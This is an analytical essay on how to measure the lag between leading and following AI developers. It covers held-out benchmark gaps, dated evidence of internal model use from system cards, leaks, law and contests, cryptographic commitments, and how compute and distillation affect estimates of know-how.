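According to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws. That was slightly above its figure for Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released to selected users about two months earlier. On ExploitBench, Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 78% for Mythos 5. Nobody had verified these scores when Z.ai announced them. They suggest that the lag is shorter for finding flaws than for exploiting them, which would help explain a longer lag on an index that mostly measures exploitation.

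### Why held-out tests show longer lags

The most common explanation is that open-weight developers train towards public tests. The two software benchmarks in CAISI's test of V4 Pro fit this well, as the model was five points behind Opus 4.6 on the public SWE-Bench Verified and 16 points behind on the secret PortBench. But the benchmarks also test different skills. SWE-Bench Verified involves fixing faults in existing programs, while PortBench involves rewriting programs in another language. A model could be worse at rewriting programs even if it hadn't been trained towards SWE-Bench Verified.

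Public tests are also often older and easier. All three models in the table scored above 90% on every mathematics benchmark, so these scores can't show a large gap between them. A harder set of mathematics problems might separate the models even if it were public.

#### Long tasks

Open-weight models may struggle more with long tasks, which UK AISI suggests as a second possible reason that they trail by four months on a public index but eight on METR's tasks. In the institute's cyber tests, the same open-weight models were further behind on the range than on the narrow tasks. Both kinds of test are private, so the secrecy of the questions can't explain that difference. Results on public tests also fit this explanation. Kimi K2 Thinking did nearly as well as GPT-5 on written questions in science and mathematics but much worse on Cybench, where a model has to work through many steps.

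Open-weight models can also come out ahead on a test with new questions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a test from November 2026 by the Israeli security company A Security. The company built new web applications with planted flaws, so no model could have trained on them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in each run and GLM-5.3 found 86%. None of the five closed models, from Google, OpenAI and xAI, found more than 86%.

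Each set of applications contained 14 flaws, so 93% and 86% differ by one flaw, and A Security tested no Anthropic model. The result is therefore poor evidence that open-weight models are better, but decent evidence that new questions alone don't produce a lag of many months. A Security gave every model the same 100 leads and ran it inside its own system of four agents, so the models had less planning to do than on the UK range.

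METR's tasks may be another exception. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US* reports that Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, used METR's data to estimate a gap of 4.4 months in September 2026. That is about half the upper limit the UK institute had found a year earlier, although the tasks are private and many are long. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief has described its report as partly advocacy. The estimate also depends on fitted trends in which the length of task that open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, the gap would vanish in roughly a year, so it would be unwise to rely on the trends for long.

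#### Data and feedback

According to the threshold comparison, large closed developers probably have more varied training data and more business customers who report problems. A model trained on a narrower range of problems would do worse on anything unfamiliar, whether or not the questions were secret. This explanation is plausible, but a weakness at long tasks would produce almost the same results, because long tasks are also less familiar. None of these tests varied only the training data, so they can't show how much it matters.

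#### Getting the best out of a model

Testers may also know less about how to get the best performance out of open-weight models, a process called elicitation. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai when it tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, and the scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. UK AISI did no special tuning for the open-weight models in its cyber tests and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result.

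Bad hosting can't be the main cause of every long lag, because CAISI ran V4 Pro itself, confirmed that its installation reproduced a published score, and still found an eight-month lag. Poor elicitation on long tasks is harder to rule out. CAISI gave the models the same simple agent software, which makes the comparison fair, but a model may do much better with software designed for it. An institute could measure this effect by letting each developer supply its own agent software and rerunning the held-out tasks.

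## Records and testimony about work done in secret

To convert a release lag into a development lag, an outsider needs to know how long each developer held its result before releasing it. That information has to come from sources other than test scores: company documents, staff, leaks, court cases, reports to regulators, and contests that developers enter with unreleased models.

Almost all of this evidence sets a latest possible date for the result. If an outside tester ran a model on July 10, the model was working by then, but it may have been working since the spring. Evidence for an earliest possible date is rarer because it has to show that the developer did not have the result yet. A remark that the model was still in training is probably the best evidence an outsider can get.

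Developers may also prefer an early discovery date because it supports a claim to have been first, or a late one because it makes them look prompt in telling regulators and the public.

### System cards and outside testers

Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe its tests and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview dates the start of the model's internal use to February 24, 2026, 42 days before its announcement on April 7. Anthropic had reviewed an early version for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely, so that version was working by about February 23.

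Anthropic had some reason to prefer a late date for when Mythos came into use. Its latest risk report had covered no model more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, and the longer Mythos had been in use, the more readers might ask why the report left it out. But an early date would make Anthropic's lead look longer. The date Anthropic gave is better evidence than most because many employees would know if it were wrong.

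The holding time was much longer when measured to general release. *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026) points out that the public still couldn't use Mythos four months after staff had started using it.

OpenAI is usually said to have held GPT-4 for seven months, from the end of pretraining to the release on March 14, 2023. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 offers some support for this figure. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the card dates the start of OpenAI's recruitment of outside experts to test the GPT-4 models to August 2022, which was 6.4 to 7.4 months before the release. The model kept changing after August, so this is how long OpenAI held an early version.

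miclchen also lists the dates on which outsiders got access to later models. An AI model compiled the list and miclchen spot-checked it. Each date gives a minimum holding time.

| Model | Outsiders had access by | Release | Minimum holding time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | early March 2024 | May 13, 2024 | about 10 weeks |
| o1-preview | September 3, 2024 | September 12, 2024 | 9 days |
| GPT-5 | July 10, 2025 | August 7, 2025 | 28 days |
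| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 13, 2025 | November 24, 2025 | 11 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | January 24, 2026 | February 5, 2026 | 12 days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2, 2026 | April 23, 2026 | 21 days |

These minimums can be far below the real holding times. Testers had o1-preview for nine days before its release, but the first reports of Q* had appeared ten months earlier. The table therefore can't show whether companies now hold models for less time than they used to, since it may only show that they give testers less time.

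### Staff statements and leaks

Employees sometimes say when they first saw a model. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that attacks the company's own models to find their dangers, told Bloomberg about Mythos: "Within hours of getting the model, we knew it was different." Futurism's *Myth or Legend?* repeats the remark. It suggests that Mythos was already very capable when his team received it, but Graham gave no date, and he was speaking for a company that had just publicized how powerful the model was.

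Even a senior source can give an ambiguous date. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier. Anthropic had released two models under that name, in June and October 2024. Anthropic held the model for two to five months after training if he meant the June release, or six to nine months if he meant the October one. He was writing about how far DeepSeek had caught up, and an early training date made Anthropic's lead look longer.

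Leaks can reveal dates that a company would rather not publish. In late March 2026, The Information reported on a memo in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that a model code-named Spud had finished pretraining. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*, he expected to have a very strong model within a few weeks. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) identified Spud as the model that OpenAI released on April 23. Some outsiders had assumed that it would come out much later, because a month seemed too short between pretraining and release.

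Altman had a motive to describe the model as far along. He was writing to staff while Anthropic was doing better with business customers, and good news about the next model would reassure the employees. The person who leaked the memo may have had other motives, which readers can't judge.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on March 29 that Fortune had obtained a leaked Anthropic post describing Mythos as far ahead of every other model in cyber capabilities. Rivals therefore had a public hint about Mythos at least nine days before the announcement.

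#### Who knew the Chinchilla rule

DeepMind published its Chinchilla rule in March 2022. Buck and Anders claim in one sentence of their essay that people at Anthropic and OpenAI already knew it, but they give no document, named witness or date. Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, is well placed to hear such things because he frequently talks to researchers at the leading companies, and some of them tell him what sound to him like important proprietary secrets. However, people who worked on a problem can easily come to believe that they knew the answer before a rival published it. They also have a motive to say so, because it makes their laboratory look less like a follower.

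"Knew" is also ambiguous. Someone may have suspected that existing models were too big for the amount of text they were trained on, a team may have measured the best ratio of model size to training text, or a company may have committed a large training run to that ratio. Only a measured result would count as a working result here. A dated internal memo would settle the question, as would a large model that followed the rule and finished training before March 2022. GPT-4 can't settle it, because its pretraining ended about five months after DeepMind's paper.

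The claim is plausible, because OpenAI had published its own scaling laws in 2020 and several of the people who worked on them had moved to Anthropic. But it is a single unsourced statement, which isn't enough to estimate a lag in months.

### Courts and California's SB 53

Lawsuits can bring out internal emails and planning documents with their original dates. These dates are hard to change afterwards, but each side chooses which documents to show the court. In a dispute over stolen trade secrets, the company that sues wants to prove that it had the method first, and the accused company wants to prove that its own staff had already worked it out, so both look for early dates. Judges often seal technical exhibits, and a case can take years, so court records are more useful for studying past lags than for estimating the current one.

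California has a faster reporting channel, but the public can't see the reports. Its law SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in an archive of AI policy documents.

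Developers submit the summaries through a confidential portal linked from Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. Only officials who specifically need the information may read them, and the state's public records law does not apply. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators amended the bill to remove these internal risk assessments from public disclosure. From January 2027 the office will publish a yearly report, but it will cover only safety incidents, in aggregate and without names.

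Even the officials may not learn when a model first worked, because the law requires summaries of risk assessments but not the date of a first result or first internal use. If reports are quarterly, a model that staff start using just after one report could go unmentioned for three months, more than twice the time between Mythos Preview's first internal use and its announcement. Developers must also publish a transparency report with each new model, which has to include the release date but no earlier date.

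A developer filing these summaries has a motive to give a late date, since an early one could lead people to ask why it didn't assess the model sooner. But the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. It also requires a developer that blacks out part of a published document to keep the full text for five years, so a court could still recover a date that the public never saw.

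### Contests held on a set day

A contest can show what several developers' models could do at about the same time. Students sat the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for schools, on July 15 and 16. OpenAI announced on July 19 that one of its unreleased models had scored 35 of the 42 points, enough for a gold medal, and Google DeepMind announced the same score for its own unreleased model on July 21. The problems were new, so the models can't have trained on the answers.

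Someone who looked only at product releases would have put OpenAI well behind Google in mathematics, although both had a gold-level model by mid-July 2025. On August 1, Google began selling access to a faster version of its model that it rated at bronze level. Later that month, *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) noted that OpenAI's model would stay unreleased for months.

Both companies had a gold-level model by the July 2025 contest, but either could have had one for some time before that, so the contest doesn't show who was first. In July 2024 Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points, one short of gold, so its first gold-level result presumably came later. If so, OpenAI can't have been more than a year behind, since it had its own by July 2025. OpenAI announced no result in 2024, so there is no similar limit on how far ahead it might have been.

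Entrants also choose whether to disclose their results, and a company whose model does badly can say nothing, so silence after a contest is poor evidence that a company has no such model. The Olympiad's own markers graded Google's answers, while three former medallists graded OpenAI's. This difference affects the reliability of the scores more than that of the dates.

Solutions to open research problems can also reveal what an unreleased model can do. In October 2026 OpenAI published hundreds of mathematics manuscripts that such a model had written. Like a contest result, publication shows that the model had the ability by that date, but a rival's match is harder to recognise. Once a proof is public, another model can copy it or learn from it, so proving the same theorem again shows little. A rival would have to solve different open problems, and mathematicians would have to agree that they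 were similarly difficult. A fresh contest avoids this because everyone gets the same new problems at the same time.

### Why "first internal use" is often an interval

A model changes during training, and developers save versions along the way, called snapshots or checkpoints. The version that Anthropic's staff began using on February 24 was an early one, while most of the scores in the system card come from the final one. A few people must have used the early version during the 24-hour review, before it went to the rest of the company.

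Versions of the same model can differ greatly. An earlier version of Mythos Preview finished UK AISI's 32-step network simulation in three of ten attempts. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that a newer version finished it in six of ten and was the first model to finish the institute's second simulation. Mythos may therefore have first become able to do a given task at any point between its first version and its last.

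Intervals like this can go straight into the earlier formula, with R for the release lag. The shortest development lag combines A's shortest possible holding time with B's longest, and the longest lag does the reverse:

R + h_A(min) − h_B(max) ≤ development lag ≤ R + h_A(max) − h_B(min)

The range for the development lag is as wide as the ranges for the two holding times added together. If each holding time has a six-week range, the lag has a twelve-week range. The two extremes are less likely than the values in between, because each requires one holding time to be at the top of its range and the other at the bottom, but nobody has enough data to say how much less likely.

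### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, 2026 (*Introducing GPT‑5.5*, 2026), 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish UK AISI's 32-step simulation, but reports differ on how often it succeeded. OpenAI's system card lists one success in ten attempts, using a version representative of the launch model. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) gives two in ten, from UK AISI's report a week after launch, and AISI later gave three in ten.

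GPT-5.5 matched Mythos if a match means finishing the simulation at least once. Ten attempts are too few to tell whether the two models were equally reliable. A model with a true success rate of 30% would succeed two or fewer times in ten attempts about 38% of the time. Mythos was clearly better on some other tests, including ExploitBench, so the dates below apply only to the simulation.

The release lag is 16 days, counted from the announcement of Mythos because it had no general release. Counting from February 24 gives 58 days, but that compares one company's internal date with the other's public date. scaling01 also used Mythos Preview's announcement date, because nobody knows when most of the other models first became available internally.

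To estimate the development lag, we need a range for each holding time. Mythos may have been able to finish the simulation on February 24 or only shortly before April 7, so Anthropic's holding time was zero to 42 days. The best evidence for OpenAI's earliest date is Altman's public remark on March 11 that OpenAI was training what he hoped would become the best model in the world, probably GPT-5.5. If that model couldn't yet finish the simulation, OpenAI held the result for at most 43 days.

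Outside testing helps set the lower end of OpenAI's range. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 between April 2 and April 9. If the later version could already finish the simulation, OpenAI had that ability for at least 14 days.

| Assumption | Anthropic's holding time | OpenAI's holding time | Development lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both could do it only on the day they went public | 0 days | 0 days | 16 days |
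| Any dates in the two ranges | 0 to 42 days | 0 to 43 days | −27 to 58 days |
| The early Mythos could do it, and so could GPT-5.5 by April 9 | 42 days | 14 to 43 days | 15 to 44 days |

The last row seems the most likely. Graham's remark suggests Mythos was already very capable when his team got it. OpenAI says the GPT-5.5 versions SecureBio tested differed slightly from the launched model, so the launched model could probably do much the same things, although SecureBio didn't test it on the simulation. That would put OpenAI two to six weeks behind. The middle row is safer, but it doesn't establish which company was first.

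None of these bounds is certain. Mythos must have been working before February 24, and each week earlier would add a week to the longest possible lag. The bound for GPT-5.5 depends on what Altman meant on March 11. He may have been describing reinforcement learning on a model that had already finished pretraining, in which case GPT-5.5 could have had the ability earlier than the table assumes.

OpenAI can't have developed GPT-5.5 in response to Anthropic's announcement on April 7. It had finished pretraining the model by late March, and SecureBio was testing a version of it five days before the announcement. OpenAI could still have used the two weeks between the announcement and the release to improve the model's cyber skills, or it could have brought the release forward.

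#### Why the forecasts were wrong

When Anthropic announced Mythos, it expected another company to take six to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber capabilities, Axios reports. CFR's *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point* mentions reports that OpenAI was about six months behind. OpenAI matched Mythos on the UK simulation in 16 days. Anthropic's forecast may still be more accurate for other tests, but its staff clearly didn't know how close OpenAI was on this one.

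A lead over the trend is also different from a lead over a rival, and insiders at one company confuse the two as easily as outsiders do. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on its cyber index. But the trend was based on models companies had already released, so it couldn't include a model OpenAI was still testing.

### Is inside access worth 2.5 months?

In May 2026 Buck Shlegeris and Anders tried to estimate how much more the staff of AI companies know than people outside. Shlegeris imagined choosing between a job at a leading AI company, with the private information that comes with it, and a crystal ball that shows him what he would otherwise learn *n* months later. He judged that the two would be equally useful for making AI go well if *n* were 2.5.

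The number is his own judgement and is close to the median guess of the company staff he asked. He doesn't say how many he asked, and he would like someone to do a proper survey. He weighed three kinds of private information: how companies train models to behave safely, how capable their unreleased models are, and which algorithms they use. He thinks employees' biggest advantage is in safety training and their smallest is in algorithms, partly because outsiders can already learn a lot about how training works from open-weight models.

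Using 2.5 months as the holding time in the formula would be a mistake, because the crystal ball comparison measures how useful private information is to a safety researcher, averaged over many subjects. A discovery that a company hides for ten months may add little to that average if the company has few such secrets, or if Shlegeris doesn't think they affect safety. A rival trying to copy an algorithm would weight the subjects in almost the opposite way.

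Shlegeris already hears rumours from inside the companies, so most outsiders would gain more than 2.5 months from joining one. He thinks a technical employee learns more than half of what the company's chief executive knows and someone like him doesn't. The 2.5-month estimate covers only one company's secrets, so an employee would still have to wait, or listen to gossip, to learn about the others.

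Shlegeris expects the advantage to shrink in the short term, but to grow again if one company gets far ahead by using AI to speed up its own research. In that case, two and a half months would also contain much more progress. The estimate suggests that a well-connected outsider in early 2026 was not missing many long-held secrets. It is weaker evidence than a dated document, but it covers a wider range of work.

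### Proving a date without revealing the work

A developer could prove that it had a result by a certain date without revealing it. Robert Hooke did this for his law of springs by publishing an anagram in 1676 and the solution two years later. The modern equivalent is to publish a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file of any length. In practice, nobody can work out the file from the hash or make a different file with the same hash.

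The developer writes up the result as a file *m*, adds a long random string *r*, and publishes only

c = H(r, m)

where H is the hash function. Months or years later it reveals *r* and *m*, and anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the answer is *c*. The random string stops rivals from guessing likely files and testing whether any of them produces the published hash. The hash has to appear somewhere that the developer can't alter later, such as a newspaper or a public archive.

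If companies published hashes of their records, their motive to claim early dates would no longer be a problem, because they couldn't backdate a published hash. But a hash gives only the latest possible date for the work. A company that wanted to look slow could delay publishing its hash or never publish one.

A hash also doesn't show that the file is correct. This hardly matters for a mathematical proof, because mathematicians can check the proof once they see it. But a company could make up a statement that its model scored 90% on some test. To make the score checkable, the company could publish a hash of the model's parameters instead of a hash of the statement. An auditor could later check that the parameters matched the hash, run the test again, and confirm that a model with that ability existed on the earlier date. The parameters would never have to become public.

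A company could also cheat by publishing hashes of hundreds of different guesses and later revealing only the one that turned out to be right. To rule this out, it could publish exactly one hash a month and agree to reveal every file eventually. Even knowing that something has just worked can help rivals, and a fixed schedule keeps them from inferring this from the date of a hash.

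## Studies that separate know-how from computing power and copying

Even if researchers had every developer's internal records, they couldn't tell from the time between two equal test scores how much later the follower learned the method. A shortage of computing power makes the lag in capability longer than the lag in knowledge, and distillation makes it shorter. Both effects probably distort figures for Chinese and open-weight developers, most of which have less computing power than the leading American companies and probably use distillation.

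### Compute and method in 809 models

Matthias Mertens, Natalia Fischl-Lanzoni and Neil Thompson of MIT tried to separate compute from method statistically. For *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* they collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They recorded each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the multiple-choice exam MMLU, and fitted this equation:

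ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β log₁₀(c) + period effect + developer effect + residual

Here y is the model's score, corrected for guessing, and c is its training compute. Models released in the same period share a period effect, with three periods of nine to twelve months each. Models from the same company share a developer effect, although smaller developers are grouped with others of similar size. The residual is the part of a model's score that the other terms don't explain.

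The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times as much compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.2. Any other effect, of size e, is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 10^(e/β). The effect for the last period is 0.69 relative to the first, which gives the 7.5-fold gain from progress common to the whole field.

The researchers then used a Shapley decomposition to divide the differences in scores among these influences. Companies with the most compute may also have the best methods, so the credit each factor gets depends on which one enters the regression first. The Shapley method averages each factor's contribution over every possible order. Suppose compute alone explains 40% of the differences in scores, the developer's identity alone explains 30%, and the two together explain 50%. Compute adds 40 percentage points if it enters first and 20 if it enters second, so its share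 is 30%. The developer's identity adds 30 or 10, so its share is 20%.

In the real data, compute explained 32% of the differences among all 809 models, and 45% among the 122 models from ten major developers. Progress common to the field explained 3 to 10%, depending on the sample, and company-specific advantages explained 14 to 34%. The remaining 32 to 47% was specific to individual models. The paper's introduction gives 14 to 18% for company-specific advantages, apparently because it leaves out the samples split by model size.

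Most of the 809 models are far from the frontier, so these shares don't explain why the top models perform best. The study examines that question by comparing Llama 2 70B, the top model of the first period, with GPT-4.5, the top model of the last period.

| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 |
| Progress common to the field | +0.7 |
| Company-specific advantage | +0.3 |
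| The individual model | −1.3 |
| Total, after rounding | +2.5 |

Compute alone more than accounts for the improvement, and the paper attributes 80 to 90% of frontier performance to it. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute, so the paper relies on an outside estimate, as it does for 15 other models. When the researchers left out all 16, the top model of the last period was DeepSeek-V3, and compute was still the largest contribution, at +1.5. But the printed contributions add up to only 1.2, while the two scores imply an improvement of about 1.8, so the ranking of the contributions is more reliable than the percentages.

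The study also excludes ten reasoning models, including o1, because the data don't cover the compute these models use while answering. Adding them made progress at the frontier look less dependent on scale. Reasoning was probably the most valuable new method of those years, so the main results likely understate how much methods matter.

### How to read a developer effect

A developer effect is how much better a company's models score, on average, than models from small developers with the same compute in the same period. The table converts some of the published coefficients into compute.

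| Developer | Compute advantage over small developers |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | 62 times |
| Microsoft | 61 times |
| OpenAI | 10 times |
| Google | 6 times |
| DeepSeek | 2.3 times |

The table does not reliably rank companies by how much they know. OpenAI's standard error is so large that its true advantage could be anywhere from nothing to several hundredfold, and DeepSeek's advantage is not clearly different from zero either. The companies at the top of the table were also far from the frontier for most of this period.

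The researchers count good datasets, skilled engineering and teacher models as part of a company's "secret sauce", so a company that distilled a rival's model would appear to have a secret of its own. The study's main example of efficiency is Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which reached a low score threshold with about a fiftieth of the compute that Google's Flan-UL2 needed. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model and training the result on the larger model's outputs. The compute recorded for Minitron appears to leave out the compute Nvidia used for the larger model.

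A developer effect also can't show a secret leaking out, because the regression gives each company one fixed effect for the whole two and a half years. If one company had a method four months before the others, the benefit would mostly fall within a single period, partly raising the company's effect and partly ending up in the residuals of particular models.

After controlling for company and period, a major developer's model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. Comparing one model from each of two companies therefore gives little evidence of which company has the better methods.

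### A tenfold gap in computing power

In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) combined. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, April 2026), Anson Ho asked whether a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute could make up the difference by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the outputs of their models. Each of these narrows the gap only if it helps the developer with less compute more than it helps the leaders.

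Ho doubts that poorer developers invent faster. Scarcity pushes them to try risky ideas that save compute, but AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments, and richer companies can run more of them. Richer companies also pay better, with junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earning about twice as much as those at DeepSeek after adjusting for the cost of living. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a University of Chicago team, also found that the largest algorithmic advances of the past needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. If that still holds, developers short of compute will eventually lack know-how too, and no statistical method can fully separate the effects of the two shortages.

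Copying methods helps, but it takes time. A developer that understood a rival's method on the day of release might still need three months to train a new model, while the leaders kept improving. MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, which Ho takes as evidence that they can't get most of what they need by copying. But they may be running some of those experiments to find new methods. Leaders can copy too, especially from open-weight developers that publish their work.

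#### How much distillation saves

Ho thinks distillation helps followers most and guesses that it reduces the compute they need severalfold, though he calls the evidence patchy. When DeepSeek trained small Qwen models on R1's outputs, the models reached GPQA Diamond scores that would otherwise have taken several times as much pretraining compute, and MATH scores that would have taken at least a hundred times as much. This difference suggests that distillation transfers some skills much better than others, so a lag measured on competition mathematics could be much too short.

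Wider sets of tests suggest smaller savings. The open model Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as much text. Distillation was only part of its training, so it saved at most a factor of six. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models OpenAI distilled them from, and people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. But the mini models do noticeably worse on some tests, particularly those requiring a lot of factual knowledge.

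A follower doesn't need much data to distil a rival's model. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens, the pieces of text a model processes, to distil R1. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting at least 10 million exchanges with Claude, which could amount to 100 billion tokens. Even so, Ho expects followers to need their own large-scale reinforcement learning to get good at a wide range of reasoning tasks, so they would still have to learn part of the method however much they copied.

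#### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10^24 operations. Ho guesses that o1 took 4 × 10^25, ten times as many, but calls this speculative. He assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the extra training for reasoning took relatively little computing power.

If the guess is right, DeepSeek roughly matched o1 on some benchmarks four months after o1's preview, using a tenth of the compute. DeepSeek may have had more efficient methods or learned from other companies' models, or o1 may have been inefficient by OpenAI's own standards. A tenfold difference between two models is well within the 41-fold spread that the MIT researchers found after accounting for which company built each model. The case is good evidence that a follower can come close with much less compute, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek knew more than OpenAI.

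### What a month of methods is worth in compute

Suppose methods improve r-fold a year, meaning that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls to 1/r of what it was. A developer whose methods are L months behind then needs

r^(L/12)

times as much compute to do equally well. At r = 3, a lag of four months costs it 1.4 times as much compute, and a lag of eight months costs it 2.1 times as much. Doubling r to 6 raises these figures to 1.8 and 3.3.

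Nobody knows r very well. The figure of about three comes mostly from a 2024 study by Ho and others. From 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, they estimated that the pretraining compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved roughly every eight months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study for a range of two- to sixfold a year.

The MIT study's 7.5-fold gain works out to about 3.5-fold a year, counting from the middle of the first period to the middle of the last. But the regression puts all of that gain between the first and second periods. Among the major developers alone, the total gain was only 2.2-fold, with an error large enough that there may have been no gain.

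In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) give a central estimate of sixfold a year for the gain from better methods. They compared Llama models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way to measure how much compute alone raises capability. They then attributed the rest of the improvement at the frontier to better methods, leaving out distilled models. The estimate depends heavily on which Llama models they use. It is fourfold a year with Llama 2 and twentyfold with Llama 3.1, and the full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold.

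*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, gives the highest figure, a 16- to 60-fold improvement a year. It draws a trend through the most compute-efficient models released from 2023 to 2025 and, unlike the 2024 study, includes gains from training after pretraining. It probably overstates progress in methods, because newer models are more likely to have trained towards the benchmarks, and distilled models can look efficient without any advance in method. But even Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who criticised the analysis, agreed that threefold a year is too low for this kind of catching up.

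A much lower figure is also possible. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the efficiency gain at 2023 levels of compute to two changes, the switch to the transformer (the network design that language models now use) and the Chinchilla rule. The total gain is much smaller in small training runs. For a tiny model trained with 10^16 operations, a decade of progress might have raised efficiency about 20-fold, compared with an earlier study's estimate of 22,000-fold. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) calculates that the gains that don't depend on scale are only about 1.1-fold a year. He pools this with three other estimates, including one based on the falling price of running open-weight models, and gets 2.5-fold a year, with a range from about 1.5 to 7.5.

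| Estimate | r | Compute cost of a 4-month lag | Compute cost of an 8-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains that don't depend on scale | 1.1 | 1.03 times | 1.06 times |
| Tadepalli, four estimates pooled | 2.5 | 1.4 times | 1.8 times |
| Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | about 3 | 1.4 times | 2.1 times |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 1.8 times | 3.3 times |
| MIRI, low | 16 | 2.5 times | 6.3 times |
| MIRI, high | 60 | 3.9 times | 15 times |

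Some of this disagreement is about what to measure. MIRI's figure helps estimate how soon a follower can cheaply reach a level that leaders reached long ago. A lower figure, perhaps three to six, seems better for valuing what only the leader knows today, because it is closer to how fast methods improve at the frontier.

Even the frontier figure reflects more than algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data may account for most of the improvement. If so, a follower could know exactly how a leader trains its models and still be behind, because it would have to collect or generate similar data itself.

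### How much of a seven-month lag is knowledge?

These figures allow a rough estimate of the knowledge lag behind a measured capability lag. Let g be the yearly growth in the leaders' training compute, so that compute and methods together improve by g × r a year. Suppose the follower has 1/C as much compute as the leader, is K months behind in methods, and gains as much from distillation as it would from S times as much compute. If the follower's capability lag is L months, then

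(g × r)^(L/12) = C × r^(K/12) / S

The left side is how far the leader has moved in L months, and the right side is how far the follower is behind the leader today. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, so g is 5.

A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, all of its know-how, and no help from distillation would be about ten months behind in capability at r = 3 and eight months behind at r = 6. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's index, slightly less than either figure, so the shortage of compute could account for the whole lag.

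Distillation changes this conclusion completely. The table shows how far the follower lags in methods if it is seven months behind in capability and has a tenth of the compute.

| Saving from distillation | Lag in methods at r = 3 | Lag in methods at r = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months ahead | 2 months ahead |
| Twofold | about level | 2.5 months behind |
| Threefold | 4 months behind | 5 months behind |
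| Fivefold | 10 months behind | 9 months behind |

Ho's guess of a severalfold saving suggests that the last two rows are closest to the truth, and that Chinese developers are some months behind in methods as well as in compute. But the result also depends on the size of the compute gap. Ho's tenfold figure is for total spending by a few companies, and the gap between particular training runs may be smaller. With a fivefold gap, a threefold saving from distillation and r = 3, the lag in methods would be almost twelve months instead of four.

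The calculation also treats gains from distillation and from better methods as separate, although some estimates of r may already include distillation. Until someone measures both the compute gap and the saving from distillation for the same pair of developers, a seven-month lag in capability could reflect almost any lag in knowledge up to about a year.

### The value of a stolen method

RAND, a policy research organisation, has used the threefold figure to argue that developers should protect their methods better. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) warn that theft could "compress years of AI progress for adversaries" and that stolen methods could help a country partly make up for a shortage of chips. They don't estimate what any particular theft would be worth, but converting months to compute gives an idea of the scale.

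At r = 3, a thief who started two years behind and took everything the leader knew would gain as much as from a ninefold increase in compute. A rival eight months behind in methods would gain as much as from a 2.1-fold increase. If that rival also had a tenth of the leader's compute, the theft would cut its total shortfall from about 21-fold to tenfold. RAND's claim about years is therefore plausible for a newcomer but too strong for the leaders' closest current rivals.

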